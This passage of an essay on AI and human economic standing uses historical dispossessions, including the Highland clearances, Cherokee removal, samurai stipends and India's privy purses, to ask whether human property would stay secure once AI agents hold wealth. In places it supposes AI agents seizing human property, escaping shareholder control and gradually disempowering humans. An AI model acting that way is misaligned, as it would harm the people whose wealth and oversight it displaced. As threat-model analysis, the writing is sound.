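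Tenants also kept some military value after 1746, though the army now wanted them more than the chiefs did. *Military Recruiting in the Scottish Highlands 1739-1815* (Mackillop 1995) describes recruiting as a business through which both landlords and tenants earned something from the British state. Landlords raised regiments on their estates and offered land to families whose sons enlisted. On the Sutherland estate, a family with a son in the local defence regiment got a five-year lease, and one with a son in the 93rd Regiment got seven years. Mackillop thinks these leases explain why large evictions there began only in 1807, seven years after the 93rd was raised.

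In 1813 the people of Kildonan, also in Sutherland, tried to use their military service to avoid removal. They said their brothers and sons were fighting Napoleon, and they chose a pensioner from the 93rd Regiment to take their petition to the Countess of Sutherland. The removal went ahead. They had supplied soldiers in return for fixed-term leases, and when those leases ended they had only a moral claim.

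Scottish law applied to landlord and tenant alike, but it gave most tenants very little. Devine reports that the great majority of small tenants had no lease and held their land from year to year. On some estates, between a third and a half of the people were subtenants who paid the landlord no rent directly. Many Highlanders believed they had a right to land, but no court recognised it. A landlord needed only a writ from the local sheriff court to evict them. In 1816 a court in Inverness tried Patrick Sellar, an agent of the Sutherland estate, over deaths during an eviction, and the jury acquitted him.

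Landlords on the west coast and in the islands valued tenants as workers for longer than landlords elsewhere, because tenants there burned seaweed to make kelp, an alkali used in soap and glass. This work employed 25,000 to 30,000 people by 1815, and landlords divided farms into small plots, or crofts, to house them. Many landlords also supported an act of 1803 that made emigration more expensive. The kelp industry collapsed in the 1820s, and the potato crop failed in 1846. Landlords who had tried to keep people from leaving now evicted them, offering a choice between nothing and a passage to North America or Australia. Landlords and charities helped about 16,000 people to emigrate during the famine years.

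Suppose a sheep farmer offers a landlord 150 pounds a year for a glen where tenants live. The landlord could change his mind about keeping the tenants without feeling any differently about them.

| Period | Tenants' rent | Income from recruiting | Cost of famine relief | Landlord's income if the tenants stay | Does he gain by evicting them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | £100 | £60 | £0 | £160 | No |
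| Peace | £100 | £0 | £0 | £100 | Yes, by £50 a year |
| Famine | £20 | £0 | £40 | −£20 | Yes, by £170 a year |

In the famine years, the landlord in this example could pay for every tenant's passage and still make a net gain. Landlords had other motives too, and some spent heavily on resettling people. But the tenants in this example lose their homes even though they are no less loyal or hard-working than before.

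Differences within the Highlands give better evidence that labour mattered. In the south and east, landlords also evicted small tenants to create larger farms, but these farms grew crops and needed many workers. Devine finds that eviction did less harm there because people could often find work or a croft nearby. Sheep farming in the north and west needed few people. Sutherland had about 15,000 sheep in 1811 and 130,000 in 1820. The usual advice was to employ one shepherd for every 600 sheep, so the larger flock would have needed about 217 shepherds. The estate moved 8,000 to 9,000 people to the coast between about 1810 and 1825. Tenants in both regions lived under the same law and had lost the same military role, so the demand for their labour probably explains much of the difference.

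The land was also poor, and most Highlanders had lived close to hunger long before the evictions. *Cruelty, Grievance, Denial* (Dublin Review of Books, 2007) quotes the historian Eric Richards, who describes the clearances as one of many attempted "solutions" to the problem of keeping a population on infertile land. Poor land explains why landlords found it hard to support everyone in the 1840s, but not why sheep farmers got so much of the best low-lying ground, which they wanted for winter grazing.

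Prejudice made eviction easier to defend. Sellar compared the Highlanders' position to that of America's native peoples under the colonists, and some newspapers later described Gaels as a lazy race. But many landlords were Highlanders themselves, and small tenants in the Lowlands also lost their farms to agricultural improvement. Prejudice seems to have mattered less here than profit and weak tenancies.

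In 1886 Parliament gave crofters secure possession of their land. By then the army no longer depended much on Highland recruits, yet Mackillop finds that the memory of their service helped justify interfering with landlords' property. The same appeal to military service had failed in Kildonan, but it now persuaded a wider public. Crofters had also organised rent strikes, and many had gained the vote in 1884. The act protected those who remained, but large numbers had already emigrated.

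### The Cherokees

In 1791 the United States signed a treaty guaranteeing the Cherokees all the land they had not given up. Many Cherokees later took up the kind of farming American officials recommended, and some grew rich, including planters who owned enslaved people. The Cherokee Nation adopted a written constitution in 1827 and started a newspaper the next year. By 1835 the Nation had about 16,000 people east of the Mississippi, in Georgia and three neighbouring states.

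Georgia responded by declaring that its laws replaced Cherokee laws on Cherokee land. It barred Cherokees from testifying against white people in court, so a Cherokee family who saw a settler take their cattle couldn't give evidence against him. Congress then passed the Indian Removal Act of 1830, by 102 votes to 97 in the House of Representatives. The Act allowed President Andrew Jackson to negotiate the exchange of Native land in the east for land west of the Mississippi.

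The Cherokees sued Georgia, but in 1831 the Supreme Court refused to hear the case because it held that they weren't a foreign state. In 1832, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, it ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. The case concerned a missionary whom Georgia had imprisoned for living there without a state licence. Georgia kept him in prison for most of another year and went on distributing Cherokee land to its citizens by lottery, and Jackson did nothing to stop it.

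At the end of 1835, a small group of Cherokees without authority from their government signed a treaty giving up all the nation's eastern land for $5 million and territory in what is now Oklahoma. The nation's elected leaders protested with a petition carrying about 15,000 names. The Senate ratified the treaty with one vote more than it needed. In 1838 soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokees from their homes and held them in camps before the journey west. Historians often estimate that about 4,000 people died, though some give much lower or higher figures.

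Assadi argues that this was a mistake even in terms of American self-interest. He contrasts Jackson with Thomas Jefferson, who had wanted Native peoples to give up hunting for modern farming. Assadi told AXRP that they might then have needed only a tenth of their land and could have exchanged the rest for tools and training. He calls this a semi-coerced sale and doesn't claim that it was just. He thinks Jackson abandoned the policy out of racism and because the government couldn't keep settlers off Cherokee land. This later hurt the United States, because other tribes no longer trusted its promises and fought harder.

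Jefferson and Jackson look less different in the historical record. In 1802 Jefferson's government promised Georgia that it would end Native ownership of land within the state as soon as it could do so peacefully. The next year, Jefferson wrote to a territorial governor that he would be glad to see leading Native people run up debts at government trading posts, because they would then sell land to pay them. He expected Native peoples either to become American citizens or to move beyond the Mississippi. He gave more weight to Cherokee consent than Jackson did, but he already assumed that Americans would eventually have the land.

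In December 1832 Jackson threatened to use force against South Carolina for refusing to collect a federal tariff, so weakness alone does not explain why the government failed to act against Georgia. He may have avoided a confrontation with Georgia partly to stop it from joining South Carolina. Either way, the Cherokees lost because their rights mattered less to him than other political aims.

Assadi is right that removal was expensive. The Seminoles of Florida fought it from 1835 to 1842, in a war in which about 1,500 US soldiers died and which cost the United States at least 30 million dollars. But the war began before the United States forced out the Cherokees, so the Seminoles were responding to the general policy of removal, not to the betrayal of the Cherokees. The United States also kept making treaties with other tribes until 1871, despite their distrust. Those tribes often signed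 because they expected worse if they refused.

As with the Portuguese Inquisition, the people who profited didn't pay most of the cost. Georgians who won the lottery got 160-acre farms or 40-acre gold-mining plots for a small fee, while the federal government paid the Cherokees and the soldiers. A coalition of AI agents might face the same problem if a few members could seize human property while others paid for the damage.

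Another dispute over Georgia's land gives more reason to doubt that insecurity spreads from one owner to the next. In 1795 the state's legislators, many of whom had taken bribes, sold speculators about 35 million acres in the west, much of which belonged to Native peoples. The next legislature cancelled the sale. In 1810, in *Fletcher v. Peck*, the Supreme Court ruled that the state couldn't take the land back from later buyers who had bought in good faith, and Congress eventually compensated people with claims to it. American courts and politicians thus protected investors with a doubtful title while failing to protect the Cherokees, who had a treaty, so white landowners had little reason to fear that they would lose their own land.

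The United States also no longer needed the Cherokees as military allies, though they could still have resisted it. About 500 Cherokees had fought under Jackson against the Creeks in 1814, while the United States was at war with Britain. After that war ended and Spain gave up Florida, no rival empire in the region could arm Native nations or seek their support.

The Cherokees produced crops and livestock, but Georgians could do without their work because planters already had enslaved labourers and wanted more land for cotton. The discovery of gold in the late 1820s made the land even more attractive. Prejudice decided who could be dispossessed, since even a rich Cherokee with a plantation couldn't testify against a poor white man. By the time of the land lottery, Georgia's laws on testimony and jurisdiction had already denied the Cherokees the same legal standing as their neighbours, which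 shows that a shared legal system can be taken apart before property is seized.

### Aboriginal Tasmanians

Assadi's main exception is Tasmania, where he thinks total expropriation was probably profitable. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago, and he writes that its small population gradually lost many skills. Some anthropologists thought the Tasmanians could no longer make fire, though others dispute this. He also says they had no authorities the British could negotiate with. He thinks the wide gap in technology and the lack of shared property law set the case apart.

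The British founded a colony in Tasmania in 1803, when the island had several thousand Aboriginal inhabitants. For the first two decades the colony was small, and the two sides sometimes traded. Sealers got skins and food from Aboriginal groups and also abducted women. Then settlers arrived in large numbers to raise sheep, and the colonial population grew from about 2,000 in 1817 to more than 20,000 in 1830. Their farms spread across the grasslands where Aboriginal people hunted.

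Aboriginal groups fought back with spears, clubs and fire. They killed about 200 colonists, and colonists killed many more Aboriginal people. The governor, George Arthur, declared martial law in 1828. Two years later he sent more than 2,000 soldiers, settlers and convicts in a line across the settled districts to drive out the remaining groups. They captured two people in several weeks.

The Tasmanians' technology was therefore good enough to make conquest difficult, and the British eventually negotiated. Arthur employed George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, who travelled with Aboriginal guides and persuaded the surviving groups to stop fighting. When two of the most feared groups surrendered at the end of 1831, they had only 26 members in total. The colonists had imagined a much larger enemy, and might have offered even less if they had known how few were left.

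Robinson moved about 200 people to Flinders Island, off the northern coast. In 1846 eight of them petitioned Queen Victoria, writing that they were free people who had given up their country under an agreement with Arthur and had kept their side of it. Arthur had said the British made a fatal error by not making a treaty when they first settled Tasmania. Both accounts contradict Assadi's claim that negotiation was impossible. The Tasmanians had no single government, but they had leaders who could make an agreement and groups that would keep it.

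Historians know a good deal about why the exiles died out, though Assadi says the reasons are still not fully understood. Influenza, pneumonia and tuberculosis spread through the settlement, where housing and water were poor and few children were born. When the government closed it in 1847, 47 people were left. The word "extinct" is misleading, because descendants of Aboriginal women and sealers, and of a few other survivors, still live in Tasmania. Assadi acknowledges the sealers' descendants but doubts many other people's claims to Aboriginal ancestry.

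His claim that there was no shared law is better supported, though this was partly a British decision. Officials in Tasmania claimed that Aboriginal people were subjects of the Crown, but bought no land from them and recognised no title. Courts could try Aboriginal people but wouldn't hear their evidence, because they couldn't swear a Christian oath. In 1825 and 1826 the colony hanged four Aboriginal men for killing colonists, but it never hanged a colonist for killing an Aboriginal person.

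They had no military value to the colony, which had no rival nearby and wanted no local allies. Settlers had little use for their labour because the government supplied convicts to work on the farms. Many colonists also regarded them as less than human, which made the killing easier. These conditions occurred together, so the case can't show that the lack of shared law would have been enough on its own.

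Tasmania may also be less exceptional than Assadi suggests. California's Native population fell from about 150,000 when the United States took over in the 1840s to about 30,000 by the early 1870s, after years of disease, killing and forced labour. American officials negotiated 18 treaties with Native people in 1851 and 1852, but the Senate refused to ratify any of them. Californian ranchers did want Native workers, but they could often take them by force and replace those who died.

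### What each people kept

The losses differed a great deal, even though all three peoples lost most of their land.

| | Highland tenants | Cherokees | Aboriginal Tasmanians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Most survived, though hunger and disease killed some | Perhaps a quarter died during removal | Only a small number survived |
| Movable property | Most kept it, but landlords could seize cattle for unpaid rent | Some kept livestock or enslaved people; many lost goods to looters | Almost nothing |
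| Compensation | No right to any; some received a coastal plot or a passage abroad | 5 million dollars, western land and payments for some buildings and fields | Food and housing in exile |
| Legal standing | Remained British subjects with access to the courts | Kept their own government in the west for about 60 years | Could not testify or claim title to land |

People with more legal standing generally kept more. The Cherokees' treaties failed to save their eastern land but helped the nation survive as a government that could sign contracts, run schools and make later claims against the United States. Highland tenants had weaker rights to land but stronger rights as persons, so their landlord could evict them but not kill them. Legal standing might not be enough, though, for humans who depended on property income. A Highland family that lost its farm could look for work in Glasgow or Canada,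 but people whose labour nobody wanted could not fall back on work if they lost their property.

Disease killed many Cherokees and Tasmanians, and its effects are hard to separate from those of bad law. The three cases are famous because they ended badly. Historians write less about people who lost their usefulness and were left alone, so these cases can't show how often that happened.

Aboriginal workers in northern Australia fared better in some respects. Cattle stations there relied on their cheap labour well into the twentieth century, so many families could stay on their ancestral land. In 1966 an industrial tribunal ruled that the workers should receive equal wages from the end of 1968. Many owners then cut their workforce, as helicopters and trucks were also replacing stockmen, and families had to move to settlements and the edges of towns.

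They lost work and often their homes, much as the Highland tenants had. But they had gained the right to vote in federal elections in 1962, and many could now claim public benefits. In 1976 the Australian parliament passed a law that let Aboriginal people in the Northern Territory claim some of their traditional land. Australia, a rich democracy, could easily have ignored this small group, which had too few votes to win these rights alone. The group depended on the support of other Australians, most of whom still had jobs and real power over their government. If most humans lost their economic value at the same time, there might be no such majority to support them.

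## Do privileged groups keep their income after they lose their force?

The Highland tenants, the Cherokees and the Tasmanians had no part in making the laws that dispossessed them. Humans who own land and companies would start from a stronger position, because humans wrote the existing laws and hold nearly all the wealth. A closer precedent for them is the elites who gave up ruling or fighting and then lived on income that someone else had promised to respect.

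### Japan's samurai

For more than two centuries, Japan's samurai received hereditary stipends, mostly in rice, from the lords they served. In return, the samurai owed military service, though the country was largely at peace and many worked as officials. In 1868 samurai from a few southwestern domains overthrew the shogun, the country's military ruler, and formed a government in the emperor's name. The samurai class then made up 5 or 6 per cent of about 30 million people, according to Sakeda and Akita's *The Samurai Disestablished*. In 1871 the new government abolished the lords' domains, so it had to pay the stipends itself.

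By 1873 samurai stipends took as much as half of state revenue, according to Samurai Archives, an online reference on Japanese history. The government had also just introduced conscription, so it no longer needed a hereditary class of soldiers.

Nakamura's *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)* shows that cuts to samurai stipends began well before the stipends ended. By January 1870 the shogun's former retainers had lost about four-fifths of their income. In late 1873 the government put a tax of up to 35 per cent on stipends and offered to buy out the smaller ones for as much as six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds. About 95,000 samurai eventually accepted, and in August 1876 the government ordered the rest to exchange their stipends for government bonds.

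| Annual stipend | Recipients | Value of the bond, in years of stipend | Interest rate | Interest as a share of former income | Average interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yen or more | 519 | 5 to 7.5 | 5% | 34–44% | about 3,000 yen |
| 100 to 1,000 yen | 15,377 | 7.75 to 11 | 6% | 46–74% | 98 yen |
| Less than 100 yen | 262,317 | 11.5 to 14 | 7% | 88–98% | 29 yen |
| Stipends that holders could already sell | 35,304 | 10 | 10% | about 100% | 27 yen |

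Most samurai could not live on the interest these terms gave them, and had to find work or sell their bonds. A poorer samurai with a stipend of 30 yen might receive a bond worth 420 yen, which paid 29 yen a year. That was nearly as much as his stipend, but earlier cuts had already made the stipend very small. The interest came to 8 sen a day (a sen was a hundredth of a yen), while an unskilled labourer earned 24 sen. A poor family needed at least 100 yen a year.

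The former lords lost a larger share of their income but remained rich. In 1869 the government had set each lord's personal income at a tenth of his domain's revenue, which Nakamura thinks was more than many of them had been spending on themselves. Sixty-seven people received bonds worth over 100,000 yen each. The lords pooled much of this wealth in their own bank, the Fifteenth National Bank, which lent mainly to the government and paid dividends of 10 to 12 per cent a year.

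No court could make the government keep paying stipends. Samurai could enforce the old promise only by fighting, and some did. In 1877 Saigo Takamori, a hero of the 1868 revolution who had left the government, led a revolt of samurai from Satsuma, now Kagoshima prefecture. The government's conscripts defeated him, though it took eight months and a great deal of money, and the stipends did not return.

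Lost income can't fully explain this revolt. Nearly all the 10 per cent bonds went to Kagoshima, so many samurai there kept their whole stipend as interest. But they had lost their monopoly of military service and, in March 1876, the right to wear swords. Inflation after the war reduced what the bonds could buy and pushed down their price. By 1882 or 1883, former samurai held only about 18 per cent of the bonds issued in the prefectures for which Nakamura has figures.

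Nakamura calculates that the combined income of lords and samurai from stipends, and later from bonds, fell by 58 per cent between 1869 and 1879, before allowing for inflation. The government justified the cuts by saying that stipends had been payment for service to a lord, so there was no reason to pay them once that service had ended.

Some samurai were willing to give up their stipends. In 1874 Abei Iwane, who had served on the losing side in 1868, wrote to his governor to complain that local officials wouldn't let him give up his. He argued that anyone who lived on unearned income deprived the country of labour. Sakeda and Akita estimate that only 10 to 20 per cent of the samurai in his area were willing to give up theirs.

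### India's princes

When British rule ended in 1947, about 550 Indian states still had their own princes. These states covered 48 per cent of the new country's territory and held 28 per cent of its people. Britain had protected the princes' thrones, and few princes could resist the Indian government alone. Most soon agreed to join India and then to give up their states. The ruler of Hyderabad held out, and the Indian army invaded in 1948.

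In return, the government promised each ruler a tax-free annual payment called a privy purse. The Supreme Court of India's *H.H. Maharajadhiraja Madhav Rao Jivaji Rao Scindia Bahadur of Gwalior and Others* (1970) reproduces one of the agreements, under which nobody could raise or reduce the payment "for any reason whatsoever". The rulers also kept their titles, various legal privileges and all their private property. The agreement required each ruler to list his land, securities and cash by August 1948. A person chosen by the Indian government settled any dispute over whether something belonged to a ruler or to his state.

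The purses totaled 58 million rupees a year, roughly a quarter of what the rulers had previously received. In 1970 the largest was 2.6 million rupees, for the ruler of Mysore, and the smallest was 192 rupees, for the ruler of Kotodia.

The 1950 constitution seemed to make these payments secure. Article 291 charged them directly to central funds, so parliament didn't have to approve them each year, and Article 362 required lawmakers to give due regard to the rulers' personal privileges. Vallabhbhai Patel, the minister who had negotiated with the princes, told the assembly drafting the constitution that failure to pay would be "a breach of faith". But Article 363 barred the courts from hearing disputes about the agreements, and parliament could amend the constitution.

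In 1967 a committee of the governing Congress party voted to abolish the purses. Several former rulers had joined an opposition party that beat Congress candidates in that year's election, which may have made abolition more attractive to Congress. The government's stated reason was that the payments had no connection with "any current functions and social purposes" and didn't belong in an equal society. The two sides met six times, but the princes refused to negotiate a new settlement because the government could break it as easily as the old one.

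In September 1970 the lower house of India's parliament voted 332 to 154 for a constitutional amendment to end the payments to the country's former princely rulers. The upper house voted 149 to 75 in favour, just short of the two-thirds it needed. That night the president signed an order withdrawing recognition from every ruler, which stopped the payments anyway. In December the Supreme Court ruled that the order was unlawful.

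The prime minister, Indira Gandhi, then won a large majority in an early election. The Parliament of India passed *The Constitution (Twenty-Sixth Amendment) Act, 1971*, which removed both articles and ended every right to a purse. The princes challenged this too and waited more than twenty years for a decision. The Supreme Court of India upheld the amendment in *Raghunathrao Ganpatrao Etc. Etc. v. Union of India* (1993), and one judge wrote that the government could always revoke such a guarantee in the public interest.

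The purses ended after a little over two decades, even though they were cheap. When the constitution took effect, they cost about a sixth of a rupee per Indian per year, and the rulers had handed over cash balances worth more than 13 years of payments. A rich society might support everyone because the cost would be trivial, as argued earlier, but it could still have other reasons to stop paying, as Indian voters who resented the princes did.

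The former rulers kept their private property, under the same taxes and limits on landholding as other rich Indians. Some had palaces that could earn money, and the ruling family of Udaipur had already turned one into a hotel in the 1960s. The ruler of Gwalior, who brought the 1970 case, and his mother both won seats in parliament in 1971.

### England's monks

English monasteries owned a great deal of land, and about thirty abbots sat in the House of Lords. They had no soldiers and relied on the king's protection and the value people placed on their prayers. In the 1530s Henry VIII broke with the pope and needed money, so he had less use for the monasteries and a strong reason to take their land.

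An Act of 1536 closed most religious houses with an income below 200 pounds a year. World History Encyclopedia's *Dissolution of the Monasteries* reports that 67 of these houses paid a heavy fine to stay open. They stayed open for four more years at most, because every monastery in England had closed by 1540.

Supporters of the monasteries had some force for a few months. In the autumn of 1536 a rebel army in the north demanded, among other things, that the monasteries be restored. The army was larger than any force the king could send against it. He offered a pardon and a new parliament, and the rebels went home. After smaller risings early the next year, he executed many of the rebels' leaders, and he never called the parliament he had promised. *Dissolving the monasteries*, a post on the popular history blog Notes from the UK, puts the number of people executed for opposing the closures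 at about 200.

The Crown then persuaded the larger houses to surrender one at a time. The University of Sheffield's *Pensions awarded to members of the Fountains community* describes how thirty monks, their abbot and their prior signed away Fountains Abbey in November 1539. Each monk received a pension based on his rank. At Rievaulx, every monk present at the closure received a pension and permission to take a paid post in the church, according to the same university's *What happened to Rievaulx's monks after the Dissolution*. A monk typically received five or six pounds a year, about what a chaplain earned. Nuns usually got less and could not become priests.

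The former monks and nuns depended for their pensions on the Court of Augmentations, the royal department that managed the seized land. They had no independent body to make the Crown pay, and it did not always pay properly. By 1552 the pensions were a major burden on the department's revenue, and the Crown sent commissioners to every county to look for fraud. According to The National Archives, the commissioners also had to find out who was still alive and who was owed money. Even so, the Crown kept paying, and some pensioners still received money under Elizabeth I, twenty years after the last closures.

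This promise was easier to keep than the one to the samurai, because it ended when the pensioner died. If 5 per cent of pensioners died each year, the bill would fall by nearly two-thirds in twenty years. The encyclopedia article *Dissolution of the Monasteries* explains that pensions also stopped when a pensioner accepted a better-paid royal appointment, and that the Crown could then dispose of the land whose income had paid for them.

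Pensions compensated individual monks for the loss of their livings, but nobody compensated the abbeys, which as corporations could have owned their land forever. When Mary I restored Catholic worship in the 1550s, she had to leave the monastic estates with the gentry who had bought them, many of whom sat in her parliaments.

### Britain's landowners

At the start of the nineteenth century, landed families dominated both houses of the British parliament, the county courts and the officer corps. They lost these positions over about a hundred years. Voting reforms weakened their hold on the House of Commons, and the government stopped selling army commissions in 1871. Elected councils took over county government from landed magistrates in 1889. In 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to block most laws, and in 1999 parliament removed all but 92 hereditary peers from it.

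Nobody promised these families an income in return. They kept their estates under the same property law as other owners, and ordinary courts enforced it. That law had let Highland landlords evict their tenants, and it still protected landlords after other people could outvote them.

*A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) tracks the wealth of hereditary peers through probate records, which list the property people leave when they die. It finds no link between peers' wealth and the price of farmland, although earlier historians had blamed the aristocracy's decline partly on falling land values from the 1870s. It dates the decline to after the First World War. *The British aristocracy*, an article in The Conversation based on the same records, reports that peers left an average of over £20 million in today's money in the early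 twentieth century. The average fell to about £5 million after the Second World War and recovered to nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis.

Other rich people's share of wealth also fell. *Where Is the Middle Class* (2021), a study of English probate records, finds that the richest 1 per cent held 73 per cent of wealth in 1892 and 20 per cent in 1992. Inheritance taxes, which reached a top rate of about 80 per cent around 1950, applied to manufacturers as well as dukes. The peers therefore seem to have lost wealth because they were rich rather than because they were peers.

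Probate records leave out property held in trusts, so the peers' real losses were probably smaller than the records show. The averages also include families of bankers and brewers who received titles in the nineteenth century, and can hide old landed families who lost nearly everything.

Irish landlords fared worse, although they belonged to the same class and sat in the same parliament. Their tenants organised rent strikes, and most Irish voters wanted the landlords gone. An Act of 1903 lent tenants the money to buy their farms and paid landlords a 12 per cent bonus on top of the price. The landlords lost most of their estates, but received good terms while parliament still included many landowners.

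### Did ordinary property last better than privilege?

The two hereditary incomes that depended on special status ended soonest.

| Group | What they were promised | Who could enforce it | How long it lasted | What ended it | What they had left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samurai | A hereditary stipend, then a bond | Themselves, until the conscript army beat them | Stipends: 8 years after the 1868 revolution | Cost, and an army that didn't need them | A few rich lords; most samurai had to work |
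| Indian princes | A tax-free purse and private property | Courts, until parliament changed the constitution | Purses: a little over 20 years | A party with enough votes to amend the constitution | Private property and, for some, political careers |
| English monks | A pension for life | The royal department that paid it | For most, until death | Death, or a better post | Nothing to pass on; their houses lost all their land |
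| British landowners | The same property rights as other owners | Ordinary courts | Still in force | Nothing, though taxes reduced many estates | Large fortunes for many families |

Ordinary property lasted better in India and Britain. Abolishing the purses affected only a few hundred families, and no shopkeeper or farmer had reason to think he would be next. Seizing a prince's shares in a company, or a duke's farm, would have worried many other owners. This supports Grace and Assadi's claim that people are safer when they hold the same right as everyone else.

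The monasteries are an awkward case for that claim, because a right that looks general can be safe for only some of its holders. They held land under the same property law as other English landowners, and some had owned it for four centuries. Parliament could still take it, because an Act could apply to religious houses alone without threatening the gentry, who hoped to buy the land. India's government also took land from large landlords known as zamindars in the 1950s. It paid them some compensation, and a constitutional amendment of 1951 stopped them from using their property rights to challenge the laws in court.

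When Japan's government abolished the domains, it imposed heavy losses on their creditors. Nakamura finds that it cancelled more than half of the 74 million yen the domains owed within Japan and replaced much of the rest with bonds. The bonds for older debts paid no interest and sold for 16 per cent of their face value. He estimates that lenders lost about 80 per cent overall, and many of the big Osaka moneylenders went bankrupt.

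Foreign lenders did much better than the moneylenders. They claimed 4 million yen, and the government settled with 3.45 million in cash. It also let the domains repay 3.68 million yen that farmers had lent them as advance payments of tax, because it feared an armed rebellion otherwise. All three groups had made loans, but the moneylenders had only their contracts to rely on, without the threat of foreign warships or farmers' riots to back them.

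The farmers' land was also safer than the samurai's stipends. The government recognised farmers as owners in the 1870s because it relied on them for most of its tax revenue. When they rioted over the new land tax at the end of 1876, it punished tens of thousands of people but reduced the tax. The samurai of Satsuma fought a much bigger war a few months later and won no concessions.

In a society shared with AI agents, human owners would resemble the duke if the agents held land and shares on the same terms, and the monks if a law could take property from humans without making any agent feel less secure. Humans could be in either position even if their property were called "ordinary".

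Humans without property would probably depend on payments that only humans received, such as a basic income. These would look a lot like a privy purse, which the treasury paid to a particular class of people who did nothing for the state in return. But the princes were a few hundred people whom everyone else could outvote, while the recipients of a basic income would be most of the voters, for as long as human votes still counted.

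Both groups of humans would need their claims to last much longer than a monk's pension. If there were a one in ten chance each decade that those in power would cancel a promise, it would have a 73 per cent chance of lasting 30 years but only a 12 per cent chance of lasting 200. The real risk may fall once a promise becomes customary, though the princes' experience suggests that it can also rise as the people who made the bargain die.

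### Did the aristocrats become poorer, or only less important?

People who disagree about AI have drawn opposite lessons from the aristocracy. In an online reply to a proposal to bring AI agents under existing property law, Jan Kulveit wrote that groups which lost all their economic power but kept political power seem rare or non-existent. He gave the European aristocracy as an example. If he is right, humans who no longer earned or owned much couldn't expect to keep control of the state that taxed AI agents on their behalf.

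Barnett drew a more hopeful lesson in response to *Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepted that the aristocracy had lost its influence as a class through industrialisation. But he pointed out that the economy can grow, so individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and some did well by becoming industrialists themselves. He thinks humans could likewise lose relative power to AI agents and still live better than before.

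These claims are mostly compatible, since one is about political power and the other about living standards. The British evidence complicates both. Peers lost their veto in 1911, when their average wealth was close to its peak, and their fortunes shrank only afterwards. This suggests that a group can keep its wealth for a while after losing political power, but will then struggle to resist heavy taxes. Landowners had, however, been losing economic importance relative to industry for decades, which helps explain why they couldn't save the veto.

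Barnett's point holds for the peers' standard of living but less well for their wealth. A fall from 20 million pounds to 5 million is an absolute loss of three-quarters, even if trusts hid part of the remainder. In the 2010s the average was still below its level a century earlier, although the British economy had grown several times over. The researcher Beren Millidge attributes this kind of relative decline to the growth of new forms of capital that the old owners don't hold. A peer with 5 million pounds was still very rich, and he had medicines that didn't exist in Victorian times.

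The samurai do not fit Barnett's argument well. Most ended up with an unearned income below a labourer's wage, while a few hundred lords lived extremely well. An average for the whole old elite would hide this gap, and an average for all humans could hide a similar one.

The comparison with aristocrats also isn't very reassuring for people who own little. They would have neither an aristocrat's estate nor the wages that industrialisation eventually brought to ordinary workers.

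### The cases that are missing

Four cases can't show how often elites keep their income after they lose their force. These four are well documented and involve fairly clear promises, so they help show how a promise fails, but they don't represent elites in general. The record would look much worse if it included the Russian nobles of 1917, the Chinese landlords of the early 1950s and the great landowners of eastern Germany in 1945. All of them lost their estates, and many were killed or died as a result. Germany's former princes, by contrast, kept a good deal of property after losing their thrones in 1918. In a 1926 referendum, 14.5 million people voted to expropriate them without compensation, but the proposal needed about 20 million votes to pass.

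The families that survived are also easier to notice than the ones that were ruined. Britain still has rich dukes, while the descendants of a ruined noble house may not know they came from one. The size of the class matters too. In 1707 there were only 168 English peers and 154 Scottish ones, whereas nobles made up 7 or 8 per cent of Spain's population later in the century. A few hundred families with enormous estates could live on rent for generations, but a class as large as Japan's samurai mostly could not. Humans would be a class of billions, with a few very large owners and many people more like the lower samurai.

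In all four countries, the old elite also had much in common with the people who replaced it. The Japanese ministers who abolished the stipends were mostly samurai themselves. They found posts for some former samurai as officials, teachers and police officers, and in 1884 they gave the former lords new titles. Many English monks became parish priests and worked among the families who had bought their land. British landowners married the children of bankers and manufacturers. India's princes had weaker ties to the Congress politicians who ended their purses, but as fellow citizens they could stand for parliament.

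These ties gave the new elite some sympathy for the old one and a selfish reason to avoid harming it. A Victorian manufacturer could buy an estate and hope that his grandson would become a lord, so he had little reason to want lords to lose their land. An AI agent could buy the same estate, but its successors couldn't marry into neighbouring human families. Developers might train agents to care about humans, or agents might form lasting business ties with them, but neither would give an agent descendants among the humans whose property was at stake.

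## Can owning capital keep humans influential as AI wealth grows?

Human owners could become a small part of a growing economy even if AI agents respected all their property rights. This happened to British landowners, who kept their estates. Humans own nearly all wealth in 2026, and one hopeful forecast is that they will stay in charge as the shareholders of an economy that AI systems run. Beren Millidge argued against this forecast in 2024, expecting the human share of wealth to shrink towards nothing even with peace, secure property and a gradual transition.

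### Falling behind with every title intact

Millidge first points out that the main form of capital can change. Before the Industrial Revolution it was farmland, whose yield was well known. Factories and railways then earned far more than land and could expand much faster, so people who started with little overtook the landed families. Those families had the wealth to build factories, but they would have had to recognise the opportunity and sell or mortgage land to take it. AI could also bring new kinds of capital, such as computing power and the AI systems themselves, and someone whose wealth is all in a house would have no stake in them.

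An investor who can't pick winners might try to own a little of everything. Index funds do this for listed companies, but no fund holds every start-up, and much of the growth in an economic upheaval comes from new firms. Suppose humans own all the listed companies, which are worth 100. Ten years later these companies are worth 150, and new firms that AI agents founded with hardly any outside money are worth another 150. The human investors are 50 per cent richer, but they now own half of the economy instead of all of it. They can still buy into the new firms, but only at the full market price.

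AI agents might start out owning nothing and have to rent everything from humans. To keep them from accumulating anything, owners would have to charge each agent exactly what the capital was worth to it. Suppose one company owns all the computing power, and three agents could earn 10, 20 and 30 from an hour of it. The company's best single price is 20. Two agents rent, the company collects 40, and the most productive agent keeps 10, which it can invest. To get that 10 as well, the company would have to know what each agent could earn from the hour. Millidge thinks feudal landlords came close to this because they knew what a field would yield. In a new industry, the agents would know more than the owners, and competition between owners would leave the agents with even more to invest.

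Ownership also gives less control than it seems to. An investor with shares in 5,000 companies has little reason to study any one of them, while each company's managers work on it full time. Shareholders can usually stop the worst abuses, but they don't run the business. Millidge expects shareholders to have even less control if AI agents manage companies, because the agents would work faster and understand the business better than the shareholders do. Humans could then lose control of companies while still owning most of the shares.

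### How fast would a small loss add up?

Small losses compound as wealth grows, because AI agents also earn returns on whatever they keep. If humans lose 1 per cent of their share in each round of investment, their share halves in about 69 rounds and falls to a tenth of its original size in about 229. If they lose 10 per cent each round, it halves in fewer than seven.

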